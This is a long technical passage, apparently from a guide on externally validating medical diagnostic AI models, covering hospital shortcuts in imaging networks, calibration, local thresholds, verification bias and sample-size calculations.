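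| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on data from both had about the same AUC as the one trained on that hospital alone. Its higher AUC of 0.931 on the combined data came from pairs in which the case and the control were from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the cases in the two collections and NIH supplied 80% of the controls, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

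A network can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an image were a strong clue, but the network could also recognize an NIH image from most of its regions alone.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had a prevalence of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise, but the gap of 0.26 in the unbalanced version is far too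 large to be due to chance.

Developing a score at one hospital doesn't prevent the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients' portable X-rays from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The invented hospital would have the same problem if it scanned its sickest patients on one machine, as imagined earlier.

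The extreme case is a dataset in which all the cases come from one source and all the controls from another. Many teams built COVID-19 detectors from such data in 2020. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied their approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They trained a network on 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, taken from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without it. Its AUC was 0.995 on held-back images from these sources and 0.70 on images from Spain. They also trained a network on the Spanish images, where cases and controls came from one region, and its AUC fell from 0.992 on held-back Spanish images to 0.76 on images from the first dataset.

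They then took one image from a COVID-19 patient and one from a healthy patient and swapped the small markers that show left and right. This raised the healthy patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

### Newer models and very large image collections

Many current systems start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, often without diagnoses. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers fit a small classifier to the embeddings. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find the hospital's signature despite this varied pretraining.

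Some of the evidence comes from pathology, where models read scanned slides of stained tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by de Jong and colleagues in which, for nine of ten foundation models, the medical centre could be identified from the embedding alone with 93% to 99% accuracy. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models on how strongly their embeddings reflect biology rather than technical differences between centres. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Correcting both the images and the embeddings for differences between centres reduced the problem but didn't eliminate the drop in performance.

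Studies in other fields found similar results. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models on images of white blood cells. The embeddings identified which of four scanners had taken the image at least 99% of the time, but identified which of five cell types it showed only 78% to 97% of the time. For chest X-rays, *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) found that embeddings identified which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner with 86% accuracy, and which of 37 institutions the image came from with 47% accuracy.

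These figures show that the information is available to a classifier, which may or may not use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content the same. Scanning one slide on several machines does this, and the results are mixed:

- *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that all five models it tested were affected. For most of them, slides grouped by scanner rather than by specimen. An extra training step to make the embeddings agree across scanners reduced the variation and also raised the AUC for detecting a cancer mutation.
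- A study cited in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found that the AUC stayed largely stable across scanners while the calibration changed.
- *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft tissue tumours, found three foundation models encouragingly robust, especially after the researchers added a few slides with varied staining to the training data.

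Studies also disagree on whether more pretraining data helps. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness, but in the slide-scanning study with the stable AUC, neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. *RoentMod* (2025) instead added artificially edited chest X-rays to the training set so that findings no longer always occurred together. This reduced the network's reliance on shortcuts, but models trained on much larger cohorts still did better on X-rays from two outside sources.

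A large pretrained model can therefore be a good starting point without preventing a drop in performance at another hospital. If all the invented study's cases came from one scanner, and the scanner can be identified from the embeddings 99% of the time, a classifier fitted to those embeddings could repeat the Mount Sinai result.

### How to tell the causes apart

The easiest check is to score new patients at the first hospital. If the AUC is about 0.80 there too, the problem is probably optimism, and there is no need to look for differences between the hospitals. An AUC near 0.90 rules out optimism as the main cause.

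The next step is to compare the patients' ages, severity, other diseases and reasons for testing. A more sensitive check is to fit a model that predicts which hospital each patient came from. If its AUC is about 0.5, the two groups have similar recorded characteristics. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured such differences between patients who had surgery for liver metastases at six hospitals. The more the development and test patients differed, the worse the predicted risks matched the outcomes, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.74 in two treatment groups. A good result at a second hospital may therefore mean mainly that its patients resemble those at the first.

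Bertsimas and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the patients' measured characteristics differ, from concept shift, where patients with the same characteristics have a different risk. To tell them apart, researchers can calculate the AUC that the score would have at the second hospital if all its predicted probabilities were correct there. They simulate a diagnosis for each patient from the predicted probability, calculate the AUC, and average the result over many simulations.

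In the example with look-alike controls, this benchmark is about 0.87. The fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.87 comes from covariate shift, because the patients' scores are closer together. The further fall to 0.80 comes from concept shift. The model's inputs don't distinguish the disease from the look-alike conditions, so a given score means a lower risk at the second hospital. Comparing only patients' ages and symptoms could miss this larger fall.

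**Refitting at the new site** shows how well any model of this type could do there. The researchers repeat the original training procedure on the second hospital's patients and cross-validate the result. If the refitted model also has an AUC of about 0.80, the patients or labels there are probably harder to predict, and the original model isn't the cause of the lower performance. If it reaches 0.90, the original model learned something that doesn't hold at the second hospital.

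Zech and colleagues tested networks trained at Mount Sinai and at NIH on data from both hospitals. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 at NIH, from 0.802 to 0.717, but the network trained at NIH reached only 0.750 there. About 0.05 of the fall therefore reflects a harder task at NIH, and about 0.03 reflects using a network trained elsewhere. The NIH network's AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, from 0.750 to 0.695, but that was 0.107 below the 0.802 of the network trained there. The NIH network therefore transferred less well, even though its AUC fell less.

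A model refitted at the second hospital will perform poorly if that hospital has too few cases. It can also learn local shortcuts, and some of the AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai may come from recognising the department.

**Testing within subgroups** can reveal shortcuts. Researchers calculate the AUC separately for each scanner, department or reason for testing, or match each case to a control with the same values. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched cases and controls on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray order. The first drop could reflect a harder comparison between similar patients. After the second, the AUC was close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the network could have been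 getting almost no information from the bone itself.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that respond to only one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell cases from controls, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

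To check the labels, one panel can reassess a sample of patients from both hospitals without knowing which hospital each patient came from. DeGrave and colleagues ran a simpler check. Their Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients with COVID-19 might have had normal X-rays. When they counted as positive only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the performance gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks, so neither the labels nor the model's complexity explained it.

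### What a single outside hospital leaves unresolved

The second hospital may differ from the first in its patients, machines, protocols and expert panel at the same time. In the running example, look-alike controls give an AUC of 0.80 and 24 mislabelled controls give 0.79. That difference is smaller than the chance error with 60 cases, so the AUC can't be used to tell whether the controls were look-alikes or mislabelled.

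Some of these causes can be separated at one site. A second panel can check the labels, and volunteers can be scanned on both hospitals' machines. But if the second hospital has only one scanner and sees only referred patients, every patient there shares both features, so no subgroup analysis can show how much of the fall in performance each one caused. Even with two outside collections of heart sounds, Kutlu and Çolak could not tell why one was so much easier than the other, because the collections differed in population, recording protocol, diseases, class balance and signal quality.

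An unchanged AUC is just as ambiguous, because the effects of different changes can cancel out. The healthy check-up patients who would raise the invented score's AUC to 0.94 could hide a loss of 0.04 from a new scanner. Some shortcuts also work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the original and new hospitals. Either feature could raise the outside AUC if it is linked to COVID-19 in both places. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might perform well at every hospital and still miss patients who arrive in the emergency department untreated.

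## Why can a threshold fail when the AUC holds?

Suppose the invented hospital replaces its scanner but keeps the same model and patients. The new scanner lowers every score by half a standard deviation. Every case still outscores the same controls, so the AUC stays at 0.90. But staff still flag patients at the old threshold, which used to correspond to a 10% risk of disease. Sensitivity falls from 0.91 to 0.80, and specificity rises from 0.68 to 0.83. Among 300 patients, the test misses 12 of the 60 cases instead of 5. It also flags about 40 controls instead of 78, so staff have fewer patients to follow up and no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

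A similar failure in mammography went in the other direction. Researchers ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 examinations that a Scottish screening service carried out between 2016 and 2019, and the AUC was 0.95. At the company's preset threshold, the system would have called back 48% of the women for more tests, compared with the 5% the service had called back. The company then calculated a new threshold from some of the local images. The researchers found that callbacks had jumped about threefold on four mammography machines, each time after an upgrade to the machine's own software, although the AI system had not changed. Using a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for images from after it brought callbacks down to 13%.

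### What a predicted risk of 10% should mean

On the hypothetical hospital's new scanner, 22% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease, so the score is no longer calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last.

The loosest level concerns only the average. Adding up the predicted risks in a group gives the number of cases the model expects. On the new scanner the 300 risks add up to about 38, but 60 patients have the disease, a ratio of 1.56. For ADNEX in the 894 women, Van Calster and colleagues calculate a ratio of 1.23. The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error. It is the number a in this equation, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

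log-odds of disease = a + log-odds of the predicted risk

The ideal calibration intercept is 0. On the new scanner it is 0.91, so the odds of disease are 2.5 times those predicted by the score. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%.

The next level adds the calibration slope, b:

log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

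The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitted models. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 25%. A model can be right on average and still have this fault. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability'*, about a model that predicts complications of surgery, reports intercepts very close to 0 after recalibration. The slopes in outside hospitals were also nearly ideal for deaths, but for two other outcomes, one of them kidney injury, they ranged from 0.477 to 0.88.

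Calibration at the third level means that the predicted risk matches the observed frequency all along the scale, which researchers check with a calibration plot. The horizontal axis shows the predicted risk and the vertical axis the share of patients who turned out to have the disease. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. For the new scanner the plot would pass through these points:

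| Predicted risk | Share who have the disease |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 71% |

All of these points lie above the diagonal, so the model underestimates risk everywhere, as ADNEX did over almost its whole range. A curve below the diagonal means overestimation, and one that starts above it and ends below it has a slope under 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the part of the plot around the threshold matters most, since errors in predicted risks between 70% and 90% do not change who gets flagged at a 10% threshold.

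Calibration plots are unreliable in small samples. If researchers divide 300 patients into ten groups and 3 of the 30 patients in one group have the disease, the 95% interval for that group's observed risk runs from about 2% to 27%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want confidence intervals on the curve. They also prefer the curve to single-number summaries such as the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the groups, because a single number doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

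The strictest level of calibration requires accurate predicted risks for every combination of the model's inputs. Van Calster and colleagues consider this practically unachievable, but researchers can draw separate calibration plots for subgroups.

None of these errors affects the AUC, because they don't change how patients are ranked. Patients with predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 20% have actual risks of 12%, 22% and 38%.

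### The same test at a lower prevalence

A threshold can also fail when the scanner, the scores and the AUC all stay the same, because fewer patients have the disease. At the invented study's Youden threshold, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.82, the PPV is 53% at the first hospital, with its prevalence of 20%, but only 8% at a screening clinic with a prevalence of 2%. The drop is easiest to work out in odds:

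odds of disease after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag multiplies the odds of disease by 0.82/0.18, or 4.6, at both the hospital and the clinic. It raises them from 0.25 to 1.14 at the hospital, but only from 0.02 to 0.09 at the clinic.

The lower threshold, 10%, does worse at the clinic. Among 1,000 people there, it flags 18 of the 20 cases and about 317 of the 980 controls, or more than 17 false positives for each true positive. The hospital chose that threshold because it would accept up to nine false positives for each true positive. Net benefit at the clinic is −0.017, so flagging nobody would be better than using the score at this threshold.

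Test sets with an artificial proportion of cases hide this problem. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, tested a network on images of single blood cells, in a set designed so that half the cells were infected. The network's sensitivity was 97%, and its other results imply that specificity and PPV were both about 92%. If one cell in 50 were infected, the PPV would be about 19%. Dehbi and colleagues say predictive values must be recalculated for the local prevalence before anyone uses the system.

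### A misplaced threshold or a weaker score?

Sheng, Dong and colleagues (*ORDER-DR*, 2026) trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and to flag images that call for a referral. On APTOS, a public collection, they chose a threshold that found at least 95% of referable images in the tuning set. It found 94% on held-back APTOS images. They then applied it unchanged to Messidor-2, another public collection, where it found 43% and missed 262 of the 457 referable images, averaged over three training runs. A lower threshold, chosen to find at least 99%, found 68% on Messidor-2.

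Part of the problem was the scale of the scores. Specificity rose from 92% to 98%, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.049 to 0.160. By default the model gave 86% of the Messidor-2 images the healthy grade, although only 58% belonged there. A lower threshold would help with that, but the AUC had also fallen, from 0.976 to 0.861. If the scores of cases and controls followed bell curves of equal width, finding 95% of cases with an AUC of 0.86 would mean flagging about half of the controls. Sheng and colleagues describe the model's performance at another threshold, where it found 41.5% of the referable images, as a "high-specificity operating profile". A screening programme using that threshold would miss more than half of the referable cases.

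To tell the two problems apart, researchers can find the threshold that works best on the new site's labelled data and compare it with the old one. If even the best threshold hardly helps, the score has lost discrimination, for reasons like those in the previous section. Kutlu and Çolak made this comparison with their heart-murmur networks. Aydın, Usta and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification*, made it with models that distinguish heart attacks from healthy hearts on electrocardiograms. They trained the models on 1,749 recordings from one hospital and tested them on PTB-XL, a large public collection, then did the reverse. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

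| Model and new data | AUC on new data | Old threshold | Best threshold for new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MLP, heart sounds, on Yaseen | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Electrocardiogram, hospital to PTB-XL | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| CNN-BiLSTM, heart sounds, on PhysioNet | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Electrocardiogram, PTB-XL to hospital | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the Yaseen recordings, Hybrid-MLP had a sensitivity of only 0.4% at a threshold of 0.5, but 82% at the best threshold, with a specificity of 98.5%. It ranked the recordings well, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. On PhysioNet, the best threshold raised balanced accuracy by an average of only 0.022 across the nine networks. No threshold could have done much more, because an AUC of 0.73 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.67 if the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions of equal width.

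The hospital-trained electrocardiogram model had both problems. Its sensitivity on PTB-XL rose from 16% at the old threshold to 41% at the new one, which was still poor. The new threshold, 0.05, was the lowest that Aydın and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have done better. In the opposite direction, a new threshold added almost nothing, even though the last row compares the best model at the old threshold with a different model that was best at the new one.

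Choosing the best threshold with the new site's labels can show that the original threshold is the problem, but a hospital without labelled patients cannot do this. Kutlu and Çolak also tried the Youden threshold from the training data, which needs no new labels, but it gave balanced results on Yaseen for only one of the nine networks.

### Three ways to adjust a score

The cheapest adjustment corrects for prevalence alone:

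new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease at the old site)

After correction for the clinic's prevalence of 2%, an original score of 10% becomes a risk of 0.9%, and a patient needs an original score of 58% to have a real risk of 10%. At a cut-off of 58%, the test finds only about half of the cases, but its net benefit is positive again (0.006). The correction requires only the local prevalence, so no one needs to be scored to make it. If 20 of 1,000 past patients had the disease, the prevalence is probably between 1% and 3%.

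The correction is valid only if cases score like cases at the old hospital and controls score like controls there. It would not help with the new scanner, because the prevalence there has not changed. It would also be wrong at a referral centre whose controls have conditions that resemble the disease.

Refitting the intercept and slope can handle the scanner. It takes four steps:

1. Score a group of local patients with the frozen model and establish each patient's diagnosis by the reference standard.
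2. Fit a logistic regression with the log-odds of the score as its only input, which gives a and b.
3. Use a and b to convert every later score into a new predicted risk.
4. Test the converted scores on other local patients.

For the new scanner, a is 0.91 and b is 1. An old score of 4.3% becomes 10%, and sensitivity at the 10% threshold returns to 0.91. The AUC does not change, because the conversion keeps the patients in the same order. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose and specificity fell, as expected when risks that were too low are raised.

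Changing the intercept is sometimes enough to recalibrate a score. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* tested a score for sick children at two hospitals. At one, the slope was 1.00, and changing the intercept removed the detectable misfit. At the other, where the slope was 0.72, a misfit remained.

The number of local patients limits how much a hospital should refit. With 300 patients, 60 of them cases, the margin of error in the running example is about 0.37 for the intercept and 0.26 for the slope. Even if a hospital correctly estimated the intercept as 0.91, it could say only that a predicted risk of 10% means a real risk between about 16% and 29%. Four times as many patients would halve these margins, but many hospitals can't collect that many. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* looks at a Tennessee network with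 two mostly rural satellite hospitals and proposes supplementing those hospitals' data.

### Choosing a local threshold

The third method leaves the scores alone and moves the cut-off. It suits products whose scores were never meant as probabilities, such as the software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Buderer's formula, which the World Health Organization's sample-size guidance uses, gives the number of cases needed to measure a sensitivity S to within a margin d:

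cases = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* calculated that 138 confirmed cases were needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* assumed a sensitivity and specificity of 70% and calculated a sample size of 323 people with tuberculosis and 323 without. If 5% of the people tested have the disease, finding 138 cases requires testing about 2,800 people.

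A local threshold, like the original one, looks too good on the patients used to choose it. If a hospital has 20 local cases and picks the highest threshold that flags 19 of them (95%), that threshold will flag only 90.5% of new cases on average. With 200 cases and the highest threshold that flags 190, the average for new cases is 94.5%. Refitting a slope on few patients has the same problem. To test the update, the hospital can hold back some of its local patients or use the next patients who arrive. Testing on later patients also shows whether the scores are still drifting.

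Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened people for tuberculosis in Uganda with portable X-rays and a commercial AI reader. They estimated that lowering the threshold from the manufacturer's 0.5 to 0.1 raised sensitivity from 79% to 90% and reduced specificity from 95% to 84%. The team did not test the sputum of people who scored below 0.1, and assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If 0.3% had it, sensitivity would be 66% at the manufacturer's threshold and 75% at the lower one. A local study that tests only flagged patients can't measure how many cases the threshold misses.

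A programme with few resources can choose a starting threshold without any confirmed diagnoses. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening project in Manila that ran the software on 641 old X-rays. A threshold of 27 would refer 35% of people for a sputum test, the same share as the project's radiologists had referred. The team started slightly lower, at 25, then raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks and to 32 after eight months, because the laboratory could process only about 30 tests a day.

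The first increase was based on only 88 people. The software had referred 33 of them, and 31 would have met the limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second increase may have caused the project to miss cases. Referrals fell from 32.6% to 24.7% of people screened, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. If the higher threshold caused both changes, the project missed one case for every 11 or 12 tests it avoided. Sung and colleagues had set their main thresholds on the basis that it was worth doing 50 tests to find one case.

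### One fixed threshold or many local ones?

Using the same threshold at every hospital has practical advantages. Regulators can review the evidence for one number, and if two hospitals flag different shares of patients, auditors know the threshold isn't the reason. If each hospital sets its own, an understaffed one can raise it until the queue disappears, and the missed cases may not come to light for years.

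Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to a different kind of local change: adjusting a model whenever its calibration is off without asking why. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return, developed at Hospital A and badly calibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading method, the original model will soon be right there too, and the recalibrated version will be wrong. They add that nobody has defined what counts as "local". About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately at each one is unrealistic.

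They accept recalibration once someone has looked for the cause, but admit that finding it takes expertise and data that may not be available. This is a serious limit, because a hospital whose score is missing cases now can't wait for a complete explanation. A temporary correction, tested on new patients, is better than a threshold known to be wrong.

For tuberculosis screening, WHO advises setting the threshold locally and then monitoring it. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, states that no single threshold gives the same results across products, software versions and uses. Its options for setting one range from "set and forget" to a full calibration study. A software update can also change results at a hospital that keeps the same threshold. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model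 for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 mammography examinations. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. A rule to give every examination scored 10 a second look would therefore have flagged more of these cancers after an update than before it.

Dividing patients by age and sex may also work better than dividing them by place. In Uganda, the score at which 2% of people had tuberculosis was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. Separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain is small, but staff could use the same thresholds anywhere with the same software, if they held up there.

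Regulators could keep most of the simplicity of a fixed threshold by fixing the target, such as a 10% risk or a sensitivity of 90%, and the method for finding the matching score. The threshold would then vary only for a recorded reason, such as a different scanner model or software version. For the Scottish mammography machines, once the researchers knew that the upgrade had caused the jump, they needed only two thresholds, one for each software version, instead of one for each machine.

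## What does a sound external validation require?

Suppose a second hospital is considering the invented score. Before its researchers see any results from testing it there, they have to decide what the score is for, which version to test, which patients to enrol, how to diagnose each patient and how to analyse the data.

### State the use, then freeze the model

A statement of intended use specifies which patients the score is for, when it is calculated and which decision it informs. For the invented score, it might be "adults whom a family doctor refers with suspected disease, scored at their first visit, to decide who has a biopsy". If the researchers leave this vague, they can decide afterwards that the score is meant for whichever patients it performed well in.

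A score's intended use limits which data are suitable for validating it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that most external validations rely on data that already exist or are easy to collect locally. UK Biobank, a large research collection, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data doesn't show how a score performs in anyone younger or older. The intended use also limits the inputs. If doctors will use a score before an operation to predict deaths after it, the test can't include measurements made during the operation.

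Next the researchers freeze the model, including its weights, preprocessing, threshold, software version and the rule for images it can't read. Riley and colleagues stress that external validation means applying the model as its developers specified it, without refitting. If the second hospital refits the weights, it is testing a new model that nobody else has.

Rescaling the scores to the new hospital's own average is a change that is easier to miss. If the hospital's scanner lowers every score by half a standard deviation, as in the earlier example, rescaling hides the shift. The study would report a sensitivity of 0.91, while doctors using the frozen threshold would get 0.80. If the score does need recalibration, the researchers should also report its performance before the change, and test the new version on other patients.

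### Enrol patients in the order they arrive

Consecutive enrolment means including every patient who fits the intended use between two dates. If researchers pick patients instead, they tend to pick clear-cut ones. In the earlier comparison of 487 studies, diagnostic odds ratios were 1.5 times as high when enrolment wasn't consecutive.

Studies can also lose patients after enrolment. Suppose the invented study's model can't read the scans of 6 of the 60 cases, and the researchers leave those patients out. At the 10% threshold the test flags about 49 of the remaining 54 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, but that is only 82% of all 60. The right figure depends on what would happen to the other six in practice. If the hospital sends everyone with an unreadable scan for a biopsy, it will find the disease in those six, so the study should count them as flagged and count controls with unreadable scans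 as false positives.

### Diagnose everyone, without sight of the score

Every enrolled patient should receive the reference standard, whatever their score. But doctors seldom biopsy someone who looks healthy, which causes verification bias, an error that arises when a patient's score affects whether they get a definite diagnosis.

Suppose 3,000 patients take the invented test, with the threshold set at 10%. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags but only a random tenth of the others, and the researchers analyse only the patients who had a biopsy.

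| | Everyone has a biopsy | All flagged patients and a tenth of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 550 | 550 |
| Cases not flagged | 50 | 5 |
| Controls flagged | 780 | 780 |
| Controls not flagged | 1,620 | 162 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 99% |
| Specificity | 68% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The model and the patients are the same in both columns. Sensitivity looks almost perfect because 45 of the 50 missed cases never had a biopsy, and specificity falls sharply because most of the healthy people with low scores didn't have one either. If doctors had biopsied only the flagged patients, sensitivity would have been 100% for any score.

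Researchers can correct the second column by giving each unflagged patient who had a biopsy a weight of ten, since each represents ten unflagged patients. This gives the right figures on average, but they depend on about five missed cases. By chance, the biopsied tenth could easily contain anywhere from one to nine, which would put the corrected sensitivity between 86% and 98%. The correction also assumes that doctors chose the tenth at random. If they chose the patients who worried them most, the group would contain more missed cases than a random tenth, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low.

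When a biopsy for everyone would be unethical, researchers can instead follow the unflagged patients for a fixed period, as the mammography study did for 24 months. This is much better than leaving them out, but the study then uses two reference standards, with the weaker one for patients with low scores. A slow-growing cancer that the score missed may not appear within two years, and researchers would then count it as a correct negative.

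The people making the diagnosis also shouldn't know the score. Suppose the invented hospital's expert panel sees the score and follows it when in doubt. The panel labels 10 of the 78 flagged controls as cases, and 2 of the 5 missed cases as healthy. Sensitivity rises from 92% to 96% (65 of 68) and specificity from 68% to 71% (164 of 232), although the score is no better. Similarly, whoever records the score's inputs shouldn't know the diagnosis. A doctor who already knows that a tumour was malignant may describe its outline on ultrasound as more irregular.

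### Write the analysis down first

Before the data arrive, researchers should write a plan that specifies the main measure, the threshold, the subgroups, how missing values will be handled and what result would count as success. Without this plan, researchers who find a disappointing AUC can emphasize whichever measure or subgroup came out well.

The definition of success needs particular care. Van Calster and colleagues criticise studies that declare a model validated because the new confidence interval includes the AUC from the original paper. Under that rule, a small study passes more easily than a large one. Suppose the invented score's AUC at the second hospital is 0.80. With 15 cases and 60 controls, the Hanley-McNeil interval is 0.66 to 0.94, which includes the original 0.90. With 60 cases and 240 controls, it is 0.73 to 0.87, which doesn't. A better criterion is harder to meet when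 the estimate is imprecise, such as requiring the whole interval for the score's net benefit to lie above the net benefits of flagging everybody and flagging nobody.

### How many patients?

The traditional rule of thumb is at least 100 cases and 100 controls, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept this as a starting point but argue that precision also depends on the score and the setting, especially on how widely the predicted risks are spread, so the rule can give a sample that is too small or too large.

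Their alternative is to decide how narrow the 95% confidence intervals should be and calculate the sample size needed to achieve that. This gives a sample size for each of four measures (the ratio of observed to expected cases, the calibration slope, the AUC and net benefit), and the study needs the largest of the four. For the AUC, they recommend an interval no wider than 0.1, which means a standard error (SE) of at most 0.0255.

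Riley's team thought the AUC formula couldn't be rearranged to give the sample size, so their software tries one size after another. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, found several direct solutions using algebra software and language models. In the one they recommend, C is the expected AUC, φ the prevalence and N the number of patients:

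K = C(1 − C) / (SE² × φ(1 − φ))

δ = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C)

N = [Kδ + √(K²δ² + 16K(1 − δ))] / 4

For the invented score, C is 0.90 and φ is 0.20, so K is 0.09 / (0.00065 × 0.16) = 865 and δ is 0.091 + 0.474 = 0.565. Kδ is then 488, the square root is 495, and N is (488 + 495) / 4 = 246 patients, about 49 of them cases. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives wider intervals for this score and would require about 340 patients.

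The other three sample sizes can be worked out from the bell curves, assuming the score is well calibrated at the second hospital.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed / expected cases | 0.4 | 390 | 78 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 867 | 173 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 246 | 49 |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold, as a share of its maximum | 0.2 | 225 | 45 |

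The hospital therefore needs 867 patients, nearly three times as many as the score's developers had. Under the old rule of 100 cases, it would have needed only 500, since 100 cases at a prevalence of 20% come with 400 controls. That is more than enough to estimate the AUC, but the confidence interval for a calibration slope of 1 would run from about 0.8 to 1.2, too wide to rule out predictions that are noticeably too extreme.

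The required sample size also depends on guesses about the new hospital. If the AUC there is 0.80, the AUC calculation requires 472 patients and the slope calculation about 1,190, because the predicted risks are closer together. Riley and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several plausible values.

In their example, a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, the calibration slope again required the largest sample, 949 patients compared with 347 for the AUC. They simulated many studies of the same perfectly calibrated model to see how much the calibration curves varied. With 949 patients, the observed risk at a given predicted risk differed between studies by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 233 patients, enough to include 100 who deteriorated, it differed by 20 to 25 points. Reducing the width of the slope's confidence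 interval from 0.3 to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients and narrowed the spread only to 5 to 10 points, which they found hard to justify.

The target interval widths are a matter of judgment, as Riley and colleagues say. A hospital that only needs to decide whether patients above a 10% risk should have a biopsy could reasonably accept a curve that is precise around 10% and much less precise elsewhere. If the dataset already exists and cannot be enlarged, its sample size can be used to calculate how wide the intervals will be before anyone pays for access.

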